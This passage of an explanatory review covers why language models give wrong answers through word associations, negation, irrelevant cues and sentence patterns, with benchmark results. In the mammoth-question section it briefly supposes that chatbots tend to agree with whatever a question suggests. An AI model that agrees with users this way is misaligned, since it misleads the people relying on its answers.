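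so ice wins with 62% to 38%. If "African penguin" added 3.0 to "beach" instead of 2.0, the totals would be 3.0 and 3.5, and the percentages would reverse. The two words would tie if it added 2.5.

The fact has a large effect even when the model answers wrongly. Without the 2.0 from "African penguin", "beach" would have a probability of 8%. The fact raises that to 38%, which is still lower than the probability of the wrong answer. If "nest on" added another 1.0 to both words, the percentages would stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between the totals.

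Chughtai and colleagues suggest that models add up several simple clues because this is easier than computing the answer in one long chain of steps. Giving some probability to wrong answers also adds little to a model's training loss if the right answer has a much higher score. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers may well close for a rare fact, though it is wide enough for most facts.

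Most of their evidence comes from calculating what each part adds directly to the scores. This can miss parts that affect the scores indirectly, through later parts that use their output. They also ran one kind of intervention, replacing the output of a few relation heads with output from other prompts. Performance did not fall on average, which supports the claim that these heads ignore the subject.

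### The same route to a wrong answer

Both of these studies looked at facts the models could recall, so they don't directly show how wrong answers arise. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared correct and wrong answers in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In its example, a model correctly says that Barack Obama studied in Chicago, but may use the same association to say he was born there.

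The researchers gave each model 12,293 unfinished sentences based on facts from Wikidata. Llama-3-8B completed 3,506 correctly. For every answer, they blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as driven by an association with the subject if this change was larger than the average for correct answers. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 wrong answers met this condition and 7,381 did not.

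The researchers then corrupted the vectors at the subject and at the last position, one layer at a time. The layers that mattered for correct answers also mattered for the associated wrong ones. The same changes affected the other errors much less. This test is more informative than the attention result, because they had already used attention to sort the answers.

The associated errors were more common for well-known subjects. They made up 14% of Llama-3-8B's answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, but only 1% of its answers about those with the fewest. The Obama example fits this pattern, since a model needs a lot of training text about someone to form strong associations with them.

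However, the sorting rule shows only that an answer depends on the subject, not that the two often appeared together in the training text, which Kang and Choi checked for GPT-J. A model that had learned a false statement about Obama's birthplace could make the same class of error. The interventions are therefore good evidence that wrong answers can use the mechanism of factual recall, but not that co-occurrence caused all 1,406 of them.

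### Why feed-forward layers learn the association first

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, built a small task in which an association competes with information in the prompt. Each training sequence is a string of characters that includes a special character, the trigger. Each sequence has its own target character, which follows the trigger half the time. A filler character, the same in every sequence, follows the trigger the rest of the time. Every sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next character.

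The model can learn to predict the filler from the trigger alone, much as it could learn to predict "ice" from "penguin". To predict the target, it has to find what followed the trigger earlier in the sequence.

A two-layer transformer learned the filler within a few training steps and the target only later. After training, it gave the filler a probability of about 0.5, matching its frequency in the data. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer had learned to read from places where the target followed the trigger and to ignore places where the filler followed it. So the association was in the feed-forward layer they removed, and the rest of the network could already find the right answer.

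Their mathematical analysis explains why the two parts learn at different speeds. It uses a simpler network with one attention layer, one linear feed-forward layer and all learned weights initially at zero. Let $\alpha$ be how often the filler follows the trigger, $N$ the number of ordinary characters, and $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ the sizes of the training steps for the two parts. After one step, the filler's lead over the highest-scoring ordinary character is about

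$$\eta_f\,\alpha \;\text{ from the feed-forward layer}, \qquad \frac{\eta_v\,\alpha}{N} \;\text{ from attention}.$$

The feed-forward layer receives the trigger directly at the last position, while an untrained attention layer averages over the whole sequence, which dilutes the connection between the trigger and the filler. The feed-forward layer can therefore learn the filler from a few sequences, but attention needs a number roughly proportional to $N$ to learn it reliably. A second result shows that, with unlimited data, the next training step makes attention give more weight to positions where the target follows the trigger.

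The proof covers only the first steps of training in a very small network, so it doesn't show that large models divide the work this way. Associations also don't have to be stored in feed-forward layers. When Chen and colleagues trained a model without these layers, it stored the filler in the attention weights.

The task also differs from the nesting question because its target appears earlier in the sequence. To answer the nesting question, the model has to recall from training where African penguins breed. Feed-forward layers help with this recall too, so removing them altogether would probably remove the fact along with the association.

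### Removing part of the feed-forward weights

A less drastic change is to remove only part of a layer's weights. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced a method for this called LASER. A layer stores its weights in matrices, and a matrix $W$ can be written as a sum of simple components,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where $\sigma_i$ measures the strength of component $i$. LASER keeps the strongest components and discards the rest, without any further training. The researchers tried different layers and amounts on 20% of each dataset, chose the best combination, and tested it on the other 80%.

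LASER raised GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual questions, from 13.1% to 24.0%. The gains came mainly from discarding weights in the later feed-forward layers, while discarding them in early layers reduced performance. Most of the questions GPT-J newly got right were about facts that were rare in its training text. This fits Kang and Choi's finding that the same model had more trouble with facts whose subject and answer seldom appeared together.

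Sharma and colleagues also tested what the discarded components contained by removing the strong components and keeping only the discarded ones. On questions that LASER had corrected, the model then gave either a common word such as "the" or "of" or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suspect that the components encode conflicting answers and that the full matrix combines these into a common word.

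Wrong answers of the right type are most similar to the answer "ice" in the nesting question, but the clearest examples involve common words. Chen and colleagues gave the model Pythia-1B the prompt "Madrid is located in". The full model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. After LASER, the probability of "the" fell to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300.

"The" isn't really a wrong answer here, since the full model went on to write "the north of Spain", which names the right country despite the wrong location. The model also predicted "Spain" without LASER when the prompt was changed to "Madrid is located in the country of". The CounterFact test counted only the next token, so some of the improvement may come from models giving the answer sooner instead of recalling more facts.

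LASER helped less with other models and tasks. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters improved from 35.6% to 37.6% on CounterFact, and GPT-J's score on HotPotQA, which has longer answers, was almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues found mixed results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the number of examples is the number of worked solutions in the prompt.

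| Model | One example | One example, with LASER | Eight examples | Eight examples, with LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 | 66.1 | 82.7 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 | 73.6 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

With eight examples, the usual number for this test, every model did slightly worse after LASER. The examples may already steer the model away from generic continuations, so that removing weights mostly removes useful information. Since LASER changes the network itself, the improvements are causal evidence that some of the discarded weights had been lowering accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest only that those weights may have held spurious associations, and the gains on GSM8K don't show that they did.

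### Words with similar output vectors

A word can also get a high score because its vector resembles that of another high-scoring word. For any two words $a$ and $b$,

$$s_a - s_b = (v_a - v_b) \cdot h,$$

so if $v_a$ and $v_b$ are nearly the same, the words will usually have similar scores, whatever the question is. The model can change $h$ to suit the question, but the word vectors stay fixed.

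In *Correlation and Navigation in the Vocabulary Key Representation Space of Language Models*, Peng, An and Shang (2024) studied this mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they asked it for black and white animals, the model gave its highest score to "P", which can begin "Panda". "Q" also scored well, although it hardly ever leads to a correct answer. The vectors for capital letters are close together, so raising the score of one letter tends to raise the scores of the others.

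To measure the effect, the researchers divided the vocabulary into 1,024 clusters of tokens with similar vectors. They then asked the model for examples from 60 categories and looked at the tokens it ranked 11th to 100th as the start of an answer. Tokens in the same cluster as one of the top ten led to correct answers less often, even though the model ranked them higher on average. For scientists and related categories, 50.6% of these tokens led to correct answers, compared with 64.2% of the tokens from other clusters. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers estimated that it was right about 95% of the time.

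This comparison is a correlation, because the researchers didn't move any word vectors to see whether the scores would change. Tokens in the same cluster could also differ from the others in some other way. The researchers got more direct evidence by fine-tuning the model on correct answers. Among the 100 tokens ranked highest before fine-tuning, those in the same cluster as the training answer gained probability on average, while other correct answers lost some.

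These similarities are less likely than the additive competition between "ice" and "beach" to explain a wrong first choice. Peng and colleagues found that the top few tokens were usually accurate and that the problem mostly affected lower-ranked ones. In a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the effect should raise the scores of "A" and "B" by similar amounts, favouring neither. It matters more when a model has to produce several different answers. Asking for answers other than those already found improved precision in 11 of the study's 12 main categories.

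### Other designs and larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The results also vary between models of similar size. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models and reported detailed results for four, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each of the four, they used 100 facts that the model could already recall.

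The researchers added noise to the subject's vector, which made the model less likely to recall the fact, then restored the original output of one part at a time. In GPT-2 and Llama, restoring early feed-forward layers helped most, as earlier work would predict. In Qwen and a DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention layers helped more. However, cutting the contribution of those attention layers made little difference. When the researchers instead set the layers' output to zero across five consecutive layers, attention again mattered more than the feed-forward layers in the Qwen-based models. Even causal evidence about where a model stores facts can therefore depend on which intervention researchers use.

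A prompt can contradict a fact the model has learned, for example by stating that African penguins nest on ice before asking where they nest. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) examined this kind of conflict in GPT-2 small and in Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. In both models, a few attention heads had most of the influence on which answer the model gave. The heads that favoured the learned fact did so by lowering the score of the false word in the prompt, not by raising the score of the fact.

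Strengthening these heads could correct some errors, but it can also suppress correct facts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the heads suppress copying from the prompt in general. This could be a particular problem for multiple-choice questions, where the prompt contains the right option as well as the wrong ones. The heads' behaviour also depended on the subject matter, and more so in larger models, so a change that helps with one kind of question may not help with another.

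## Words in a question that pull the answer towards them

A model needs the word "penguins" to answer the nesting question, because the question is about penguins. There is less reason for other cues to affect the answer. A word can draw a model towards answers commonly associated with that word, even when "not" rules those answers out or the word is irrelevant to the question. The grammatical pattern of a sentence can have the same effect.

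### Negation and stray words in early models

The best-known example comes from BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks in sentences. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) gave the larger version of BERT the sentence "Birds can ___", and it ranked "fly" first. When they changed "can" to "cannot", "fly" still ranked first, and its probability rose from about 0.61 to about 0.74.

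They built 42,867 negated sentences from LAMA, the collection that includes the facts Kang and Choi used. Adding "not" hardly changed how BERT ranked the possible answers. In six of the eight groups of questions, the correlation between the rankings with and without "not" was about 0.85 or higher. But the top answer stayed the same in only 31% of the everyday-knowledge questions, and in at most 54% of the questions in any group, so the bird example is more extreme than the average. For dates of birth, the top answer almost always changed, but often to nonsense.

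Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT handled negation badly because negated sentences are rare in ordinary text. To test this, they trained a smaller BERT from scratch on invented statements, half of them negated, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". It correctly completed about 90% of the statements it had seen but only 20% of new ones. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. In this experiment, including as many negated statements as positive ones was not enough, and the model handled new sentences well only after direct training on truth and falsehood.

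A second experiment used only questions that BERT had answered correctly and put a misleading word in front of them. After "Talk? Birds can", BERT filled the blank with "talk". In the largest group, with 7,034 facts, BERT lost 22% of its correct answers when the added word was random, such as "Dinosaurs?" before "Munich is located in". It lost 48% when the word was a wrong answer of the right type, such as "Somalia?", and 60% when the word was a wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly, such as "Prussia?". With 20 neutral sentences between a highly ranked wrong answer and the question, BERT still lost 41%.

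That order makes sense if a model adds up support for each answer, because a close second needs little extra support to win. But the misleading word was itself the wrong answer, so BERT may have been copying it from the prompt instead of following an association.

### Negation in current models

Negation still causes errors in 2026. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks, producing questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". They checked how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. Across all eight models, the figure ranged from 37.4% to 71.1%.

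These figures probably overstate how often negation misleads a model in ordinary use. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, since almost any other place would be a correct answer, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a typo. Yoon and colleagues removed 17% of their questions for bad grammar, ambiguity or a changed meaning, but those checks can miss questions that nobody would ask.

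Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used sentences with a more natural purpose, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They compared the scores of two possible next words, one correct for the negated sentence and one correct without the negation. Six open models chose correctly for 91.8% to 96.5% of the positive sentences but only 45.2% to 57.6% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. (One of the recorded errors, "An animal that cannot fly is a bird", happens to be true of penguins.)

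In 95% to 98% of the pairs, adding the negation moved the gap between the models' scores for the two words in the right direction, but often not by enough to change which word scored higher.

Negation is difficult for a network that mostly adds up support from separate words, because "not" doesn't favour any particular answer and can only help by changing what another word contributes. Yoon and colleagues traced part of this process in the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. One attention head normally helps retrieve the original answer by reading from words such as "Spain". The share of the head's attention on those words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model handled a negated question successfully, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its original answer.

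Doubling the change that "not" caused in a selected set of feed-forward units made the model drop its original answer in 41% of the cases where it had repeated that answer despite the negation. This is causal evidence that the model's correction for "not" was present but too weak.

Zhou and colleagues attribute more of the error to other attention heads, in the middle and later layers, which promote words associated with the negated noun. When they stopped these layers from attending to earlier words in the sentence, accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. They reported the best result over all the layers they tried, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller. The two explanations are compatible, because a model will repeat the associated answer whenever the support for it exceeds the correction, which can result from unusually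 strong support or an unusually weak correction.

Yoon and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method that exaggerates the model's own reaction to negation. If $s(x)$ is a word's score after the original question and $s(x^{\text{neg}})$ its score after the negated one, the method trains the model towards

$$s(x) + \beta\,[\,s(x^{\text{neg}}) - s(x)\,],$$

where $\beta$ is at least 1. In an invented example, "Madrid" has a score of 8 after the original question and 6 after the negated one, while "Paris" goes from 4 to 5. The model still answers "Madrid". With $\beta = 2$, the target scores become 4 and 6, and "Paris" wins. The method chooses a larger $\beta$ when the model's original answer was more confident.

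After this training on one benchmark, Gemma changed its answer for 85.0% of the negated questions in the other five, up from 46.9%, and its average score on general tests fell by less than half a point. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples did about as well on the negated questions, but the model mostly learned a new shortcut, which was to give one of a few stock alternatives. When the stock alternative was itself the original answer, the model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, compared with 34.2% before training.

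A model's accuracy can also depend on whether the same negation is written as a prefix, such as "un-" or "in-", or as the separate word "not". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a very large difference in accuracy between the two forms, so a model that passes a test with one may fail with the other.

### Irrelevant words

In most of these examples, the cue is relevant to the question. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, studied cues that should have no bearing on the answer. For example, GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". They use the term "semantic leakage" for cases where a word in the prompt unduly influences the meaning of the output.

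Many of the examples involve animals. GPT-4o gave eucalyptus leaves as the favourite food of a man who likes koalas. For a man who likes ants, it answered chocolate covered in ants. One version of Llama 2 answered bamboo for a man who likes pandas and cheese for one who likes mice. Another answered that the father of someone who likes dolphins was a marine biologist, and that the father of someone who likes tigers worked as "a tiger in a zoo".

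To measure leakage, the researchers wrote 109 test prompts about colours, animals, foods, songs, occupations and other subjects, and paired each with a control prompt that left out the irrelevant idea. The control for the koala prompt is simply "His favorite food is". They then compared how similar the two outputs were in meaning to the added concept, here "koalas". If $s_{\text{test}}$ and $s_{\text{control}}$ are the two similarities, each pair scores

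$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{control}} \\ 0.5 & \text{if } s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{control}} \\ 0 & \text{if } s_{\text{test}} < s_{\text{control}} \end{cases}$$

The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage. If the word "koalas" doesn't affect a model's output, the model should score about 50%, because either output could happen to be slightly closer to the concept.

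Gonen and colleagues tested 13 GPT and Llama models using three automatic measures of similarity. Every model scored above 50% on every measure, with averages from 61.2% to 85.5%. Two people who did not know the study's purpose also judged one set of outputs from each of two models. By their judgements, the Leak-Rate was 71.8% for GPT-4o and 66.7% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

If a share $L$ of the pairs leak and the rest split evenly, the Leak-Rate is $L + (1 - L)/2$, so a Leak-Rate of 71.8% means that about 44% of the pairs leaked, not 71.8%. This is still a lot, but the researchers chose concepts with strong associations, so ordinary prompts would presumably produce less leakage.

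The Llama models leaked more after training to follow instructions. Gonen and colleagues suggest that this training may reward leaking outputs because they are less generic and seem to contain more information. They did not test this idea.

Not all of these answers are clearly errors. A man invented for a prompt has no true favourite food, so eucalyptus is a strange answer but not an incorrect one. Writers also tend to put sentences together because they are connected, so there is some reason for a model trained on their text to connect koalas with food. The definition of leakage requires a stronger connection than natural text would show, but the Leak-Rate compares the model only with itself, not with natural text. Asking people to complete the same 109 prompts would show how much of the effect is specific to models.

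### Related but impossible endings

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether a related word can make an impossible sentence more probable than a possible one. Many tests of everyday knowledge can't answer this, because the correct ending is usually possible, typical and related to the context all at once. The researchers used sentences from earlier psychology experiments that separate these properties. For "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", the endings were:

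- "doctor", which is possible, typical and related to the context
- "patient", which is possible and related but unusual
- "guest", which is possible but unusual and unrelated
- "medication", which is impossible but related
- "stamp", which is impossible and unrelated

The last two are impossible because only a living thing can discover a cure. A model passed a pair if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. The tests had 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin, and the models were base models, which have had no further training as assistants. The table shows the percentage of English pairs that each of three models passed, with each type of sentence labelled by its ending above.

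| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| doctor | medication | 98.1 | 93.5 | 97.4 |
| patient | stamp | 97.4 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| patient | medication | 79.4 | 72.9 | 79.4 |
| guest | stamp | 79.4 | 74.8 | 77.4 |
| guest | medication | 31.0 | 16.8 | 38.7 |

The models did very well when the possible ending was also typical. In the last row, where only the impossible ending was related to the context, they usually preferred the impossible sentence. So did every English model, with scores from 16.8% to 42.6%, and no model scored above 50% in Mandarin. With 154 pairs, the standard error is about 4 points, so the best models were close to chance, but Llama and Gemma were clearly worse than chance.

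The nesting question is structured much like the last row. The correct answer, "sandy beaches", has little connection with penguins in most text, while "sea ice", where this species cannot nest, is closely connected with them.

Some endings are also more common words than others, which raises their probability in any sentence. Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency affected the results, but relatedness still mattered when they accounted for frequency and for how plausible people found each sentence.

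None of the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, did better than chance on the hardest comparison, although scores on the other comparisons generally improved with training. The researchers think that models trained on more text may rely on relatedness even more, which is plausible because relatedness is usually a good guide to which words come next.

A base model estimates what people would write, and people rarely write about guests who discover cures. A high probability for a sentence is therefore not a claim that the sentence is true. A model might still answer correctly if someone asked it directly whether a medication can discover anything. The result matters most for cloze scoring, which relies on these probabilities.

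### Sentence patterns

The grammatical structure of a question can also be a cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied grammatical templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. "Where is Paris located?" and the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both fit this template, and a model answered "France" to each.

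A template can become a cue for a subject area if it appears much more often in that area than elsewhere. For a template $\tau$ and a subject area $d$, this means $P(\tau \mid d)$ is much larger than $P(\tau)$. The logarithm of their ratio is the PMI of the template and the subject area, so the association is of the same kind as that between "penguin" and "ice".

"Paris" and "France" appear together so often that the name alone might explain the answer, so the Paris example doesn't show that grammar is responsible. To control the grammar, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own template, with deliberately vague wording. For facts about countries, one sentence read "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", where X might be Paris and Y France.

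They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on these sentences and tested five versions of each template. One kept the training wording, and the others used synonyms, antonyms, random words with the same parts of speech, or a paraphrase with different grammar. They then combined the facts with templates from another subject area, for example, putting a city and its country into a template for the genre of a creative work. The table gives the percentage of correct completions.

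| Wording | 7B, usual template | 7B, template from another area | 13B, usual template | 13B, template from another area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 92 | 51 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 | 43 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 | 49 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | 22 | 27 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 75 | 63 | 84 | 50 |

The larger model's accuracy stayed above 90% when antonyms reversed the meaning of the sentence, but fell by more than half when the training wording came from another subject area. If the models had only memorised pairs such as Paris and France, changing the template should have made little difference. Scores with random words were low, so grammar alone was seldom enough to produce the right answer, and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not a typical case.

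The vague wording makes these drops look worse than they are. "X has a fundamental association with Y" doesn't specify which fact about X the model should give, so the template was one of the few clues to whether the answer should be a country or something else, and following it made sense during training. The experiment shows that models can learn to rely on a sentence pattern, but not how much they do so when the words make the question clear.

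Shaib and colleagues also tested models without this special training. On Sentiment140, a set of short messages that a model labels as positive, negative or neutral, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 69% on templates from the right subject area and 36% on templates from other areas. OLMo 2 7B's accuracy fell from 85% to 48%. But the researchers could not see which templates belonged to which area in the models' training, so they counted a template as belonging to the right area if the model answered correctly with it. A template that already caused an error is likely to cause another when a few of its words are replaced with synonyms, whatever subject it came from, so some drop would appear even without any link between grammar and subject.

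The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they don't know whether those models were trained on the relevant data. Several of the scores are multiples of one sixth or one eighth, which suggests they were calculated from very few examples.

### The mammoth question

A single odd answer is much harder to explain than a pattern across hundreds of sentences, which researchers can compare to isolate one cue. In 2025, people noticed that chatbots often answered "yes" when asked to say in one word whether any mammoths were still alive in December. Most people would take this to mean last December and say no.

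The chatbot may have taken "December" to mean any December, which would make "yes" correct, since mammoths lived through thousands of them. But in informal tests, ChatGPT correctly said no about Steller's sea cows, steppe bison and brachiosaurs, which also lived through many Decembers.

The demand for a one-word answer might also have caused the error. Without that limit, ChatGPT still said yes, then explained that mammoths lived in places that had a December. This is weak evidence that the limit wasn't the cause, because a model that has already written "Yes" may produce text that fits it. A better test would have the model work out what the question means before answering.

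A third possibility is that chatbots tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, and a fourth is an association learned from news coverage. A small population of mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, for thousands of years after mainland mammoths died out. News stories repeated that mammoths were "still alive" when Egyptians were building the pyramids, while steppe bison got no such publicity. When the question specified mainland mammoths, ChatGPT said no.

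The association is the most appealing explanation, but it works only if the model responds to a longer cue, such as "mammoths still alive". "Mammoth" alone presumably appears with "extinct" even more often than with "alive", so simple co-occurrence would favour the right answer. "Mainland" may also have changed the answer just by making the question less familiar. Asking about "adult mammoths" would help to check this, because "adult" changes the wording without excluding Wrangel Island.

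Other changes to the question would further distinguish between the explanations. The table shows the answer each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Explanation | "Were mammoths still alive in December 2024?" | "Were steppe bison still alive in December?" | "In December, were mammoths alive or extinct?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "December" means any December | no | yes | alive |
| The model tends to agree | yes | yes | extinct |
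| "Mammoths still alive" is a familiar phrase | yes | no | alive |

ChatGPT's answer about steppe bison supports the last row, but two causes could also work together. A slight tendency to agree might be too weak to produce a "yes" for bison but just strong enough for mammoths. To detect this, a tester would have to ask about several extinct species with different amounts of "still alive" coverage, repeat each question many times in new conversations, and compare how often each answer appears.

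The tester would also need to know which model was answering. The informal tests mostly used GPT-4, but ChatGPT sometimes switched between models without notifying the user. GPT-5 answered the mammoth question correctly, so studying the error now would require access to an older model that still makes it.

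## Wrong answers on science and commonsense benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, so researchers can use it to look for the effect of word associations across thousands of questions instead of in single cases like the mammoths. Several well-known benchmarks were designed to stop models from answering by association.

### School science questions that word counts get wrong

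The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) contains 7,787 multiple-choice science questions written for school tests, mostly with four options. (It is unrelated to ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.) In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) ran two simple programs on every question to separate the hard questions from the many that such programs could already answer. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy set.

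The first program, the retrieval solver, looks for a sentence that states the answer. It joins the question to each option and searches 280 gigabytes of web text for the best-matching sentence. That sentence must share at least one significant word with the question and one with the option. The solver picks the option whose sentence has the highest search score.

The second program, the PMI solver, uses only the words that appear near each other, and works in four steps:

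1. It breaks the question into single words, runs of two or three neighbouring words, and pairs of words with a gap between them.
2. It breaks each option into pieces in the same way.
3. It computes the PMI of every question piece with every option piece, counting two pieces as appearing together if they fall within ten words of each other in the web text.
4. It averages these values for each option and picks the option with the highest average.

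Both solvers correctly answered "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", so it went into the Easy set. Web pages state that the answer is pressure, and "barometer" appears unusually often with "pressure". Both solvers failed on "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", whose options are luster, mass, weight and hardness. The answer is luster, because it is visible, while hardness has to be tested. But "mineral" appears unusually often with "mass" and "hardness".

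The penguin question shows how narrowly the PMI solver can decide. For each option, it would average the PMIs of "penguin" and "African penguin". With the values from the invented corpus used earlier, and if the other pieces of the question favour neither option, the solver compares

$$\text{ice: } \frac{4.32 + 1.32}{2} = 2.82, \qquad \text{beach: } \frac{1.00 + 5.32}{2} = 3.16,$$

and correctly picks the beach. But if one more of the 20 "African penguin" passages mentioned ice, the average for "ice" would rise to 3.32 and the solver would pick ice. The average gives a phrase from 20 passages as much weight as a word from 1,000, so a single sentence about a zoo's ice machine could change the answer.

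The PMI solver, which chooses answers by counting how often words occur together, scored 77.8% on the Easy test questions and 2.0% on the Challenge test questions, where it earned some credit for ties. Its combined score on ARC is about 53%, roughly twice what guessing would give.

Some Challenge questions involve no misleading association. A program that guessed at random would also get three quarters of four-option questions wrong, so the set must include questions on which the word counts gave no useful signal. The retrieval solver's score also depends on the text it searches. When Clark and colleagues ran it on a different collection of science sentences, its Challenge score rose from 1.0% to 20.3%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. They suspect it stayed below 25% because some of the same distractors were prominent in both collections.

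Clark and colleagues estimated from a sample that their collection of 14 million sentences mentions knowledge relevant to about 95% of the Challenge questions. One question asks what will prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response, and the right answer is competition for food. Few sentences in the collection connect the two directly, but some describe competition as a threat to a species, and others explain that a threat triggers the response. A solver that only counts how often words appear near each other cannot combine these facts. None of the more elaborate systems tested in 2018 did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge set either.

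### Options linked to the same concept

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) designed the question-writing process for CommonsenseQA to prevent answers by association. They started from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts that links pairs of concepts by relations such as "at location" or "causes". They chose one concept and three others that have the same relation to it. "River", for example, has a location link with "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley".

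A paid worker then wrote three questions about the first concept, so that each of the other three concepts was the only correct answer to one question. For example, the answer to "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" is "bridge". Rivers are connected with all three places, so the word "river" should not be enough to choose between them. Workers were also told to avoid words strongly related to the answer, such as "open" when the answer was "door". Each question then received two more wrong answers, one from ConceptNet with the same relation to the first concept and one that the worker made up.

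Nearly half of the 12,247 questions came from the "at location" relation, which is also the relation in the nesting question. One of these questions is "Where would I not want a fox?", and the first three of its five options are "hen house", "England" and "mountains". Foxes live in England and in mountains, but the right answer is "hen house" because a fox there will eat the hens.

Even if ConceptNet records the same relation for several places, writers can mention one of them with foxes much more often than the others, and the design does not control for this. "Fox" and "hen house" appear together in a familiar English saying, so a model could answer this question correctly from that association alone, even if it ignored the word "not".

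Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, argue that BERT did use relevant knowledge on CommonsenseQA. They examined which word in the question received the most attention from each answer. In the best attention head, 46.8% of these words before fine-tuning and 49.2% afterwards were the concept that ConceptNet links to the answer, against 10.5% by chance. BERT was also more accurate when these links were stronger.

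That is some evidence that BERT did not rely only on accidental features of the questions, but it does not show whether BERT used knowledge or mere association. ConceptNet lists "cage", "windowsill" and "countryside" as locations for "bird", so "bird" is linked to "cage" even when a question is about wild birds and "cage" is the wrong answer. Cui and colleagues tried to rule out simple association by counting words in a million Wikipedia documents. The linked concept made up only 1.85% of the question words that appeared most often with the answers. If these were raw counts, however, words such as "the" would rank first almost every time, and the low figure would be little evidence about whether "bird" and "cage" are associated.

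### Filtering out the easy distractors

Another way to make a benchmark harder is adversarial filtering, which removes whatever an existing model handles easily. HellaSwag applies it to the wrong endings of its short scenes. According to Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-2 generated these endings, BERT filtered them and paid workers checked them. In this kind of filtering, designers train a classifier to tell real endings from generated ones, replace the generated endings it recognises easily, and repeat the process until it can no longer tell them apart well.

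In WinoGrande, a model must decide which of two things a later part of a sentence refers to, as in "The trophy did not fit the suitcase because it is too big." WinoGrande filtered whole questions instead of endings, using many simple classifiers trained on numerical representations of the questions. It removed questions that these classifiers answered correctly too often, in order to eliminate regularities across the dataset, including ones too subtle for a person to notice.

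Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested how well larger models can guess the answers on such benchmarks. They used DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and five smaller models trained on the same data. Besides the normal test, they ran a partial-input test, in which the model chose the most probable answer without seeing the question or scene. This was meant to show whether the answer choices alone give away the correct one.

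The study also included PIQA, in which the model chooses the better of two ways to do a practical task, and Social IQa, which contains questions about people's feelings and reactions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Answers only, 44M model | Answers only, 280B model | Full input, 280B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 25.8 | 57.0 | 79.1 |
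| PIQA | 50.0 | 60.2 | 73.2 | 80.5 |
| Social IQa | 33.3 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 50.2 |
| WinoGrande | 50.0 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 71.1 |

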